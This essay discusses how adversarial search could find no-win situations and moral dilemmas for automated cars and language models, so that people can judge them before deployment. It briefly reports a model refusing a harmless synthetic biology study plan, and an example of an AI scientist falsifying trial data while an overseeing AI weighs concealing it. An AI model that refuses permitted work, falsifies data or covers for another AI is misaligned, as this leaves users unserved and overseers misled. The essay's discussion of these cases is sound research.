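# Searching for no-win situations so that people can judge them before an AI system is deployed

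## What a no-win situation is and why anyone would search for one

For an automated car, robot or language model being tested, a no-win situation is one in which every available action, including stopping or refusing, exceeds a stated risk threshold or breaks a stated rule. Engineers already use computer search to find situations in which such systems misbehave. The same methods might find no-win situations in time for people to discuss what a system should do in them before it is deployed.

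*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus suddenly veers into its lane. Braking alone would not take the car out of the bus's path. The car can swerve left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus driver steers back in time. That is unlikely given how far the bus has drifted, and a failed attempt ends in a severe offset collision, which is more likely to injure people than a full frontal one.

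The language-model case comes from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave. A user writes that they are a nurse and will sometimes ask about medications and potential overdoses. The model cannot check this. Answering may give dangerous information to someone at risk of self-harm, while refusing may fail a professional with an ordinary need and treat an adult like a child. The model can't simply refuse to be safe, because Anthropic instructs it never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

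The system under test is the car, robot or model whose behaviour testers are examining. In driving research, the car under test is called the ego vehicle. A scenario is a starting scene plus everything the surroundings do over a short time. In the bridge example, it includes the bridge, the positions and speeds of the two vehicles, and the bus driver's swerve. For a language model, the equivalent is a conversation and any instructions that come before it. A simulation is a computer model of the surroundings, in which testers can run a scenario thousands of times without hurting anybody.

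Adversarial search uses an optimiser, a program that tries many variations of a scenario and keeps the ones that bring it closer to a goal, in this case a bad outcome. It might move the bus half a metre, rerun the simulation, and keep the change if the crash got worse. When the system is a language model, the usual term is red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for failures, using people or other models. These methods are used to predict what a system will do, whereas a normative judgment is a person's view of what it ought to do. An engineer may know that the car on the bridge will brake and hit the bus, and still think it should try the gap.

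### Failures, no-win situations and dilemmas

A crash in a simulator is a failure of the system if the car had room to stop, because a good action existed and the system missed it. The remedy is to repair the software. Language models can fail in the same way. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology, although the request posed no weapons risk. People don't need to debate this case, because the model should have answered.

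Goodall also describes a car that has stopped at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on all sides, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. No good action exists, so this is a no-win situation. There is still not much to deliberate about, since the car can at most shift a little to soften the blow. (If softening the blow meant pushing into the car alongside, that would change matters.)

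Something close to this has happened on a real road. In June 2026 a speeding SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, cut across two lanes and hit the back of a driverless Waymo taxi that had stopped for a red light. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report to the US road-safety regulator. The report does not establish whether the taxi could have moved, though the neighbouring lanes may well have been empty because it was shortly before three in the morning. A second Waymo report carried by The Machine Record, from Los Angeles in September 2026, describes a crash that is even harder to classify. An SUV crossed three lanes against the direction of traffic and hit a Waymo car that had begun to slow down. The crash was a failure if a sharper manoeuvre would have prevented it, but possibly no manoeuvre would have.

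A dilemma is a no-win situation with at least two actions left worth considering, because they endanger different people or different values. Many writers use the word more loosely. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, apply "ethical dilemma" to any situation in which every choice infringes some accepted ethical principle and yet somebody has to decide. For picking out the cases that need moral deliberation, the narrower sense is more useful, and a formula of Goodall's helps to show why. For each path X that the car could take, its software would list the possible outcomes x and compute

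f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

where P(x | X) is the probability of an outcome on that path and s(x) is a number for its severity. Working out the probabilities is the hard technical part. Goodall considers the severity function the hard moral part, because it has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

For the car at the traffic signal, almost any sane severity scale ranks the softest impact as the best option. On the bridge, the best option depends on the scale. If only the car's own occupants count, hitting the bus (moderate) is better than leaving the bridge (severe). If everybody counts and the bus is full, the order may reverse, since a moderate crash for forty people can outweigh a severe one for two. Goodall asks whether it should matter that the bus is empty, or carries one passenger or three, or that the passengers are children. No simulation can answer such questions,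 however accurate its physics, so dilemmas need moral deliberation, while failures and simple no-win situations do not.

Outside traffic, no-win situations more often endanger a value than someone's physical safety. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) discuss a smart speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack in a private home. Alerting the police would break the confidentiality the device owes its user, but staying silent would leave many lives at risk. They think the device's duty in such cases is unclear and call on regulators to take an informed position, though they lean towards very strong privacy in the home.

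Only some of the conflicts that language models meet are no-win situations. In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort these conflicts into five types: between instructions, between stored and retrieved information, between ethical frameworks, between values, and between different people's preferences. If a model's training data name one prime minister and a current news article names a later one, there is a right answer. A conflict between values may not have one. In one of the paper's examples, taken from a dataset of everyday dilemmas, an AI system that oversees a medical laboratory discovers that an AI scientist has falsified data to get a drug into trials sooner. It can report the fraud, or conceal it to help the sick children waiting for the drug.

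Some no-win situations come from the rules themselves. Zhang and colleagues examined OpenAI's published specification for its models and found requests where complying breaks a safety principle and refusing breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions". A concrete situation like this, in which two applicable rules cannot both be obeyed, is a rule conflict. Rule-writers can prevent some of these conflicts. Anthropic's short list of absolute prohibitions contains only things the model must never do, so refusing always satisfies the whole list. The company accepts the drawback that the model may not break one prohibition even to stop somebody else from doing something far worse. For ordinary values outside that list, such as privacy, honesty and the protection of vulnerable people, refusing does not guarantee that the model satisfies them all.

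People who test automated driving systems mostly want to find failures, so they have little use for unavoidable collisions, which no physically possible manoeuvre would have prevented. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) reports 3,730 simulation runs, 141 of which the researchers set aside because they contained unavoidable collisions. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which devises crash scenarios with language models, uses the share of avoidable collisions as a rough measure of how useful its scenarios are. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) instructs its scenario-writing model not to produce head-on crashes or crashes in which another vehicle hits the tested vehicle from behind. Those instructions would exclude both the truck at the traffic signal and the bus on the bridge.

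These choices make sense for anyone who wants to fix software. They also make the discarded cases a good place to start looking for dilemmas. It is uncertain how many of those cases are useful, because they include cars that were simply struck from behind as well as the bus on the bridge.

### Why people should judge before deployment

A human driver who meets the bus has only a moment to react, under great stress. Yu and colleagues observe that this lack of time, together with the instinct for self-preservation, makes it hard to blame the driver on ethical grounds for hurting someone. The same excuse does not apply to an automated car, because its designers had plenty of time. Goodall points out that the car interprets its sensor data on the spot, but its decision logic dates from months or years earlier. Designers cannot avoid the choice by leaving it unmade. If nobody thought about the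 case, the car on that bridge will still act, following code that somebody wrote with other cases in mind.

The choice also applies to every car that runs the same software, since they will all handle the same situation in the same way. This makes the designers' decision much more like legislation than like one driver's swerve. Anthropic reasons similarly about its models. It suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and asking which reply would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should decline them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are harmless enough to grant even if most senders have bad intentions.

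This approach produced a fairly detailed ruling for the nurse's case. By default the model should answer, with appropriate care, unless something in the context makes the claim implausible. If the business that deployed the model has warned that users may be emotionally vulnerable, the model should probably decline. If the business has said that the model is assisting medical teams in intensive care, the model should be more forthcoming. People can disagree with this ruling, but nobody could have worked it out during the conversation.

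Germany has tried this sort of deliberation for cars. In 2017 a government commission of fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates issued guidelines for automated driving. Its members tried out self-driving cars and spent ten months discussing questions that a driver would have only moments to consider. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, commission member Christoph Lütge explains that a car facing an inevitable collision should not use age to choose between a child and an older person.

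Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, add a political reason. Even if ethicists agreed on how cars should resolve dilemmas, they argue, the agreement would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to buy the cars or share the road with them. They also hold that society needs to agree beforehand on how to resolve these cases, even if they are extremely rare. That seems right, though rarity surely affects how much of people's time a case deserves.

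### Writing the cases by hand, or searching for them

Deliberation needs cases, and usually somebody makes them up. Yu and colleagues describe GenEth, a tool with which ethicists discuss cases in a given field and software then infers general principles from their verdicts. The best-known example by far is the Moral Machine, the website behind the survey by Awad and colleagues. It showed visitors an automated car with a sudden brake failure and asked them to choose between two outcomes, one if the car stays on course and one if it swerves, in sessions of 13 cases that varied nine factors:

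- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- lawful crossing or jaywalking
- fitter or less fit people
- higher or lower social status

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

Awad and colleagues generated those cases from a template with twenty characters, among them a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog, with up to five on each side. A program drew cases at random within set constraints from about 26 million possibilities, and added one entirely random case per session. It could only produce cases that fit the template, in which the brakes have always failed, there are exactly two outcomes, and whoever is in the way dies. The bus on the bridge would not fit, because it has three paths and nothing is certain except the fall. *The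 Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) counts risk and uncertainty among the differences between programming a car for accidents and the trolley problem, the thought experiment about a runaway tram that the survey resembles. Critics have also doubted that such cases occur in real traffic at all.

The alternative is to let a search supply the cases and leave the judging to people. Chuchu Fan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues for this approach in MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, saying that rules and guardrails "can only prevent the things we can imagine happening". Fan's group built SEED-SET, a system that looks for situations people should examine before an automated system goes into service. One part of it models measurable results such as cost. Another builds on those results to model how fair the people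 affected would find them. A language model acts as a proxy judge, standing in for human evaluators during the search because people tire and become inconsistent after hundreds of comparisons. It reads a written description of what a group of users cares about, compares two scenarios at a time and picks one. SEED-SET then simulates the chosen scenario and uses the result to guide the next step.

In trials on a simulated power grid and a traffic-routing system, SEED-SET produced more than twice as many target test cases as the baseline methods did in the same time. It can find, for example, plans that protect richer districts at peak demand and leave poorer ones open to blackouts. Many of these cases will be failures rather than no-win situations, because a fairer plan was available. The trials are decent evidence that a search can follow ethical preferences that somebody has written down.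 The group has yet to run a user study, so there is no evidence so far that people deliberate better on the cases it finds.

To apply the procedure to no-win situations, testers would first define what counts as having no good option. They would then search for such situations in a driving simulator, a body of written rules, or conversations with a language model. They would discard finds that could not really happen and estimate how much the search had missed. From the rest, they would choose a few cases worth people's time, collect normative judgments on them, and turn those judgments into requirements that engineers can test.

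## Whether real traffic contains dilemmas worth asking about

Goodall made up the case of the bus on the bridge. Looking for more cases like it is worthwhile only if real traffic contains them. Philosophers and engineers have argued about whether it does for about a decade, mostly by debating the trolley problem. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's 1967 version, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Critics think that cars will hardly ever face such a choice, and that one that does should simply brake. Their opponents think that this objection doesn't rule out every dilemma, and that invented cases can be instructive even if they never happen.

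### How often dilemmas occur

No good figure exists for how often a crash leaves a driver or an automated car with a choice between victims. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan acknowledge in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) that such situations "may be exceedingly rare". Robinson, Smyth and colleagues describe them in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (2021) as rare but not impossible, though they also think it "beyond likely" that future vehicles will encounter them. Neither paper gives a rate per mile or per crash.

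Such a rate would be hard to work out, because crash records cover what happened, while a dilemma also depends on what else the driver could have done and whom that would have hurt. Investigators would have to reconstruct each crash, list the manoeuvres that were still physically possible in the last second or two, and estimate the injuries from each. Simulation results can't replace this work. The road-junction study mentioned earlier set aside just under 4% of its runs because of unavoidable collisions, but those runs came from a test generator rather than real traffic, and not every unavoidable collision is a dilemma.

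Individual cases give evidence on both sides. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the street. LaCroix (2022) recounts in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or some other object, and made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. That was a failure, not a dilemma. Truck drivers, however, can face something close to a real dilemma. When a car drifts into the path of a heavy truck, braking may not soften the impact enough to save the people in the car, and the truck driver may be able to do so only by leaving the road.

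Bonnefon and colleagues argue that dilemmas matter even if they are rare, because a single crash involving one would probably get wide publicity and weigh heavily in people's decisions about automated cars. This is a fair reason to think about dilemmas in advance, but it doesn't show that real traffic contains any.

### The argument for braking in a straight line

The philosopher Rebecca Davnall makes the most detailed case against dilemmas in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019). She considers a well-maintained car that can't stop in time and will hit something, though not another vehicle, whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking. She concludes that it should always brake in a straight line.

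Her main reason is tyre grip. A rolling tyre can push against the road only up to a certain limit, and beyond that it slides and grips less well. Braking and turning both use this limited grip, so a car that swerves has less left for slowing down. It will either hit something at a higher speed or start to skid. In one study that Davnall cites, a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h was more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h. A skid may turn the car sideways. According to another study she cites, a frontal impact at 30 mph kills 3% of drivers, while an impact on the driver's side at that speed kills 25%.

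Davnall adds that the car rarely has enough information to justify a swerve. Its sensors can't detect whether a pedestrian is drunk, and may not be able to count people who stand behind one another. Children who run into the road may jump back onto the pavement, into the path of a swerving car. Learning more about people in advance would require collecting personal data on everyone near a road, all the time. On this view, the choice is between a controlled stop and a swerve with an uncertain outcome, so the apparent dilemma isn't a real one. Some engineers agree. Davnall quotes Andrew Chatham of Google, who said in 2016 that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

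The argument is strong for city streets, but it depends on how much control a swerve really costs. Davnall treats the braking and turning forces as if they simply add up. In fact they act at right angles, and for an idealised tyre the limit is

F_brake² + F_turn² ≤ F_max²

A tyre that uses half its grip to turn therefore still has about 87% of its grip available for braking. A gentle swerve reduces the available braking only slightly, but a car that is already too close to stop will usually need a sharp swerve, which reduces it a lot.

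Davnall's own figures also leave some cases open. Robinson and colleagues point out that "just brake" is itself a policy that somebody has to defend, and they ask whether it would be right to brake into a child when the car could have swerved into a wall. Davnall mentions a rule of thumb, which she calls a simplification, that a pedestrian hit at 30 mph has a 20% chance of dying. The driver's risk is 3% in a frontal impact at that speed, but 25% if the car slides into the wall sideways. Swerving would therefore look better if the car could hit the wall squarely and under control, and braking would look better if it would slide. The better choice depends on vehicle dynamics and could differ between scenes.

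*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) reports a related objection from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who doubts that a car in a dilemma would have enough control to choose whom it hits. A slow car has that control but can usually stop, and a car going too fast to stop probably lacks it.

Simple mechanics suggests a gap between those two conditions. Suppose braking or steering can change the car's velocity by 8 metres per second each second, which is roughly what a dry road allows. A car travelling at v metres per second then needs v²/16 metres of road to stop, and about 0.7v metres to move 2 metres sideways.

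| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 6 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 10 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 20 m |

At 30 km/h, a car that has room to steer around an obstacle also has room to stop. At 100 km/h, a car approaching an obstacle passes through a stretch of nearly 30 metres where it can't stop in time but could still steer around it. Real cars take time to begin a turn and have to straighten out afterwards, so the actual stretch is shorter, and at 50 km/h it probably disappears. If dilemmas exist, they are more likely on fast roads, where there are few pedestrians and most of the potential victims are in other vehicles.

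Davnall's proof does not cover cases involving other vehicles. If a truck leaves its lane and heads for the car, much like the bus on the bridge, she accepts that braking would reduce the force of the crash relatively little. Mounting the pavement before stopping may be safer if there is enough distance and the kerb is low. In another of her examples, a tarpaulin blows in front of a car while a large truck follows too closely. Full braking may then cause a worse crash than driving into the tarpaulin. In such cases she claims only that the emergency stop is good enough to be worth considering.

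### Small risks in ordinary driving

Braking also doesn't settle how much room to leave each of the other road users, a question that comes up on every trip. A car in the middle lane with a truck on its left and a small car on its right can stay in the centre or edge away from the truck. A Google patent describes software that might edge away for the car's own safety, which would bring it closer to the small car. Goodall's formula applies to this choice as it does to a crash, and many critics of the trolley problem would rather study this kind of risk management.

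In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) tested how people would share out such risks. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move it left or right in 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely in every position, but it became more likely as the car got closer to either road user, and the total risk was lowest exactly in the middle. Each person saw one of 29 situations, which differed in how many people sat in the neighbouring cars, whether the road user on the right was a car or a cyclist, and whether the self-driving car was empty or had the participant inside.

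Participants left the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle when each neighbouring car held one person, but if one held more people, they moved it away from that car. Each one-unit increase in the ratio of passengers widened the gap to the fuller car by about 2.2 steps if the self-driving car was empty and 1.6 if the participant was riding in it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though that result was borderline.

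The shift makes sense if people care about expected deaths as well as crashes. Write p_L and p_R for the probabilities of hitting the left and right cars, and n_L and n_R for the number of people in them. The expected number of deaths in those two cars is

n_L · p_L + n_R · p_R

Near the middle, a small move to the right hardly changes p_L + p_R, but it lowers p_L and raises p_R by nearly the same amount. With five people on the left and one on the right, the move saves lives on average, but it makes a crash slightly more likely and puts the person on the right at greater risk without asking them.

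Participants who imagined riding in the car also accepted a little more risk to themselves. Earlier surveys in which the deaths were certain had found that people approve of cars that minimise casualties but would rather ride in one that protects them at all costs. A misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the new result, because in a follow-up, 50 of 57 people correctly picked the picture in which their own risk was lowest.

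The experiment is still some way from real traffic. Every collision killed everybody involved, so only the probability was realistic. The car also knew how many people were in each neighbouring vehicle, which would require cars to exchange that information. The preprint, Krügel and Uhl's *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), reports that 4,104 people took the control questions and fewer than half got both right, so the final sample may be more careful than the German public. Even so, the study is good evidence that people see a moral question in a car's lane position, which an engineer might not. The perceived risk of injury also influenced people's choices in the four experiments of De Melo, Marsella and Gratch's *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), though most people chose to program their car to save five pedestrians over its driver.

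Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied cases with even less at stake. In one, a parent rushing a child to school meets a yellow light. Across versions of the case, the parent is caring or abusive, stops or speeds up, and arrives on time or has a minor collision. The researchers asked 457 professional ethicists to rate how acceptable the parent's behaviour was on a ten-point scale. The parent's character changed the average rating by 2.4 points, and the collision changed it by about 1 point. The moral theories the ethicists favoured made no detectable difference. Cecchini and colleagues conclude from this that shared ethical settings for cars are feasible.

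That conclusion seems too hopeful, since the study compared average ratings, and people can disagree widely even when the average is the same. The largest effect is also of limited use to engineers because it concerns abusive parenting, which doesn't apply to a car the way aggressive or polite driving does.

### What invented cases are good for

LaCroix objects mainly to how engineers use dilemmas. A benchmark in machine learning is a dataset and a measure of how well a system performs on it, and several researchers have proposed moral dilemmas as benchmarks for ethical behaviour. The difficulty, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), is that moral dilemmas "have no right answer, by design." If the benchmark used data from the Moral Machine, a car would score well by choosing whatever most respondents chose. The score would measure agreement with a survey,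 and LaCroix argues that this uses the survey data as a substitute for moral facts. Three of the Moral Machine's creators took a step in this direction when they proposed a system that would make ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes.

This objection applies to a search only if testers treat the dilemmas it finds as test questions with correct answers. LaCroix accepts that dilemmas have other legitimate uses in machine ethics, and prompting people to deliberate is plausibly one of them. If people reach a decision, engineers can test whether the car follows it. Passing that test would show that the car does what people decided, but not that it acts ethically.

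Philosophers who defend trolley cases often compare them to laboratory experiments, which are deliberately unlike the outside world so that researchers can isolate one variable. The philosophical method is to take two similar cases that people judge differently and look for the reason. Keeling compares Foot's tram with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people let the driver turn the tram but forbid the operation, although each would kill one person and save five, so something besides the number of deaths must matter. Keeling then applies the point to an automated car that could save a crowd from a skidding motorcyclist by ramming and killing the motorcyclist. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do it, and most people would presumably recoil from that.

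Whether the case will ever happen is irrelevant for this purpose. Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes real gases fairly well although no ideal gas exists. Some critics object that real crashes involve risk while trolley cases involve certainty. Keeling replies that a car that weighs risks still needs values for the possible outcomes, and that trolley cases help to work out what should count in those values. In Goodall's formula, they inform the severity function but not the probabilities.

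Keeling's defence succeeds, but it gives little support to a search. If the cases don't have to be realistic, a philosopher can write cleaner ones without searching. A search is better suited to finding the combinations of speed, position and risk that a car could really meet. Sven Nyholm's work leaves room for both invented and realistic cases. He and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that reasoning about risk is different in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm 2018) reviews the trolley analogy alongside surveys of public attitudes, and in a later chapter he still finds the comparison between trolley cases and real crashes instructive.

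Robinson and colleagues worry instead that experiments with dilemmas are too unreal for the answers to be reliable. In one study they describe, people could keep money or give it up to spare someone electric shocks. Only 7% said they would keep any of the money when the question was hypothetical, but everyone kept some when it was real. In another study, 10% of people said they would push a man off a bridge to save five others, but 63% did so in virtual reality. Some experimenters concede part of this. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* says its scenarios largely exaggerate the decisions cars will face, and recommends studying everyday ones, such as how assertively a car should drive in heavy traffic.

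The gap between what people say and what they do matters less for normative judgments, since someone who pockets the money may still be right that they shouldn't have. A result from Cecchini and colleagues is a more serious problem because it concerns judgment alone. Half of the ethicists in their study read the stories, and half watched them as computer-generated videos. Those who watched rated obeying the traffic rule 1.7 points higher than breaking it, while those who read rated it 1.4 points lower. The researchers can't yet say why. If the format can reverse professional ethicists' judgments, testers have to decide how to present a scenario as well as make it realistic.

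### What a search could settle

A simulator with a good model of tyres and braking could test Davnall's claim. For each scene, testers would repeatedly run a full emergency stop and a range of swerves, slightly varying the grip and the reactions of people nearby. The simulated car should get only the information that real sensors would supply, because much of her argument depends on the information a car lacks. If braking came out best almost everywhere, she would be right, and people could deliberate about other questions instead. Any scenes where it didn't would be candidates for deliberation, and the table above suggests starting with fast roads and several vehicles. The number of such scenes wouldn't show how often they occur in real traffic, because the search deliberately looks for difficult cases.

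The studies of ordinary risk call for a different search, one for small changes in lane position, following distance or speed that move risk from one person to another while the total stays about the same. Suppose one such change adds a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a cyclist each time a car passes one. The added risk is negligible on any single trip, but over ten billion passes it amounts to ten deaths on average. Whether such a case counts as a no-win situation depends on where testers set the risk threshold and whether they apply it to one trip or to the whole fleet.

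## Setting the test for "no good option"

A search program has to check thousands of scenarios, without human help, for ones that leave the system under test with no good option, so it needs a definition of "no good option" that a computer can apply. Engineers can base that definition on physics, risk or rules, and each version identifies different situations.

### No physical way out

The physical version comes from robotics. Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama, in *Inevitable collision states* (2004), define an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot will eventually hit something, whatever path it follows. A car heading for a wall enters such a state once it is too close to avoid the wall by braking or steering. The feasible region is the set of states from which some manoeuvre still avoids harm.

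The feasible region shrinks quickly as speed increases. According to Steven LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision*, the set of states around an obstacle from which a collision is unavoidable grows with the square of the speed. Mapping this set exactly is hard. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations either label too many safe states unsafe or fail to guarantee safety, and its own method guarantees safety forever in only two special cases. Some researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate the feasible region.

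Checking one recorded crash is easier. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, replay the traffic and check every tenth of a second whether the car still had a way out. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths. A solver then looks for any sequence of braking, accelerating and steering over the next two seconds that satisfies three conditions:

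- the car obeys simplified equations of motion
- braking and turning together stay within the grip of the tyres
- the car's outline, approximated by three circles, never overlaps another vehicle's

If no such sequence exists, the collision has become unavoidable. Yan and colleagues applied this to a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where a driver had failed to give way to a car already on the roundabout. Two common danger measures flagged the danger 0.7 and 0.5 seconds before that car could no longer avoid the collision. Another, which only covers the vehicle directly ahead, missed it.

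The method gives odd answers for Goodall's bus on the bridge. Yan and colleagues make staying on the road an optional condition, and without it, driving off the bridge counts as an escape because the car doesn't touch the bus. The method also relies on hindsight. If the bus driver happened to steer back at the last moment, the gap on the right would count as a way out, although there was no reason to expect that at the time. Hindsight can also rule out an escape that looked good at the time. In one simulated crash, the tested car seemed able to dodge into the next lane, but the other driver cut in more sharply than a simple prediction would suggest, and the crash was already unavoidable.

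*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) partly corrects for hindsight. Its software edits recorded traffic so that another vehicle endangers the car under test. A collision counts as avoidable only if the car could still have escaped after continuing as recorded for a short reaction time. The escape path must stay on the road and avoid contact with other road users, except for being hit from behind. The software uses the other vehicle's future movements to find this path, so the researchers also check whether simply braking, without that information, would have been enough.

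Even a perfect physical test would predict only whether contact occurs. It wouldn't distinguish a bump at walking pace from a fatal crash or show who gets hurt.

### How cruder tests change the count

Many testing tools replace the full physical check with a rule of thumb. In *Teach-to-Crash*, a collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance in metres, for a speed of v metres per second, is

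d = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

where 6.5 m/s² is the assumed maximum braking and 1.5 m is a safety margin. The researchers applied this test to collisions from their own generator and from two others, ChatScene and PAFOT, at two target speeds for the tested car. The table gives the share of collisions that the test classed as unavoidable.

| Generator | 60 mph | 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 60% | 20% |
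| ChatScene | 76% | 21% |
| PAFOT | 69% | 69% |

The two-second window may explain part of the drop. Suppose a car drives at a constant speed into something stationary in its lane. At 60 mph it is 54 m away two seconds before impact and needs 57 m to stop, so the crash counts as unavoidable unless there was room to the side. At 48 mph it is 43 m away and needs only 37 m, so the crash counts as avoidable. The classification changes at about 56 mph, even if the obstacle had been in plain view for ten seconds. The other vehicles in these simulations were moving, so this can't be the whole explanation, and PAFOT's share didn't change. The share of unavoidable crashes also depends on the controller. When the researchers used a different one, trained on driving data, at the 60 mph setting, only 16% of the Teach-to-Crash collisions were unavoidable.

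The 5 m rule has the opposite fault. It counts free space even if that space opens up a tenth of a second before impact, too late for the car to use. The researchers call all these values heuristic and describe the result as weak evidence that a crash exposes a flaw engineers could correct.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) counts a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² along the vehicle's recorded path could not prevent it, without considering steering. To test whether six driving models would react, the researchers took camera images from real drives and inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car at the spot the vehicle would reach 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. With half a second's warning, the collision was unavoidable in 22% of the scenes from one dataset and 28% from the other. With a second or more, braking could have prevented the collision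 in every scene.

Simple arithmetic roughly accounts for this pattern. A car travelling at a steady v metres per second with t seconds of warning has vt metres in which to stop. It needs v²/16 metres, so it can stop if v is no more than 16t. The limit is 29 km/h with half a second of warning and 58 km/h with a full second. No vehicle in the benchmark was going faster than 40 km/h.

The test also assumes that the car reacts instantly. A delay of 0.2 seconds would lower the half-second limit from 29 to about 17 km/h. In the larger dataset, about 45% of the vehicles were travelling at 20 km/h or more, so the delay would raise the unavoidable share for a standing pedestrian from 28% to at least about 45%. Leaving out steering probably matters less, because a car can move only about 1 m sideways in half a second, barely enough to miss someone in the middle of its path.

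These details hardly mattered for Theodoridis and colleagues, because the driving models mostly hit the obstacle even when they could have stopped. They would matter a great deal in a search for no-win situations, where the unavoidable collisions are the ones to keep.

*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* counts a crash as avoidable only if the car's camera and laser scanner both had the other vehicle in range for at least 90% of the last 60 frames before impact, or 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. The test cars drove at only 3 m/s inside the junction, and hard braking stops a car from that speed in under half a second. Yet a crash would have counted as unavoidable even if both sensors had the other vehicle in range for two full seconds. Some of the collisions that the researchers excluded from their analysis as unavoidable may therefore have been ordinary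 failures.

### Risk above a threshold

A risk-based definition measures how much danger each action creates and for whom. Write R_i(a, s) for the risk to party i if the system takes action a in situation s. This could be the probability that person i dies. For each action, the tester finds the party in the greatest danger, and then looks for the action that makes this greatest danger as small as possible. The situation is no-win if the result still reaches a threshold τ:

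min_a max_i R_i(a, s) ≥ τ

To find out whether a no-win situation is also a dilemma, the tester compares the possible actions. One action dominates another if it is at least as safe for everybody and safer for somebody. The tester rules out every dominated action, and the situation is a dilemma if at least two of the remaining actions put different people at risk.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead and freezes in the middle of the lane. The car takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². It would need about 14.8 m to stop, including 2.8 m before the brakes take effect. That leaves 7.2 m for braking, so it hits the pedestrian at

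√(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 7.2) ≈ 8.8 m/s

or about 32 km/h. The car could also swerve while braking, left towards an oncoming car or right into a parked truck. It has time to move only about 1 m sideways, so it would probably still catch the pedestrian with a corner. The risks of death in this table are invented for illustration.

| Action | Pedestrian | Car's passenger | Oncoming driver | Highest risk |
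|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Brake and swerve left | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Brake and swerve right | 1% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Swerving right dominates swerving left because it is no worse for the pedestrian and better for the passenger and the oncoming driver. The remaining options are braking in the lane, which leaves all the risk with the pedestrian, and swerving right, which moves some of it to the passenger.

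The lowest figure in the last column is 2%. With a threshold of 1%, this is a no-win situation and a dilemma, so the search would pass it on for people to judge. At 5%, every action is acceptable, so the search would discard it.

With a threshold of 3%, the only action below the threshold is swerving right, which drives the passenger into a truck. The search counts this as a good option and again discards the case. The choice of threshold has then settled the question that people were meant to discuss, and nobody would notice because they would never see the case. This is a good reason to start a search with a low threshold, even though people will then have more cases to sort through.

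Another drawback of using the highest individual risk is that it ignores how many people are exposed. Suppose the threshold is 1% and an action exposes each of forty bus passengers to a 0.9% risk of death. That action passes, although it causes 0.36 deaths on average, while an action that exposes one person to a 2% risk fails. Goodall's formula, which adds up the expected harm, would catch the danger to the bus passengers but could miss a large risk to one person because the total would be small. Testers could calculate both the highest individual risk and the total expected harm.

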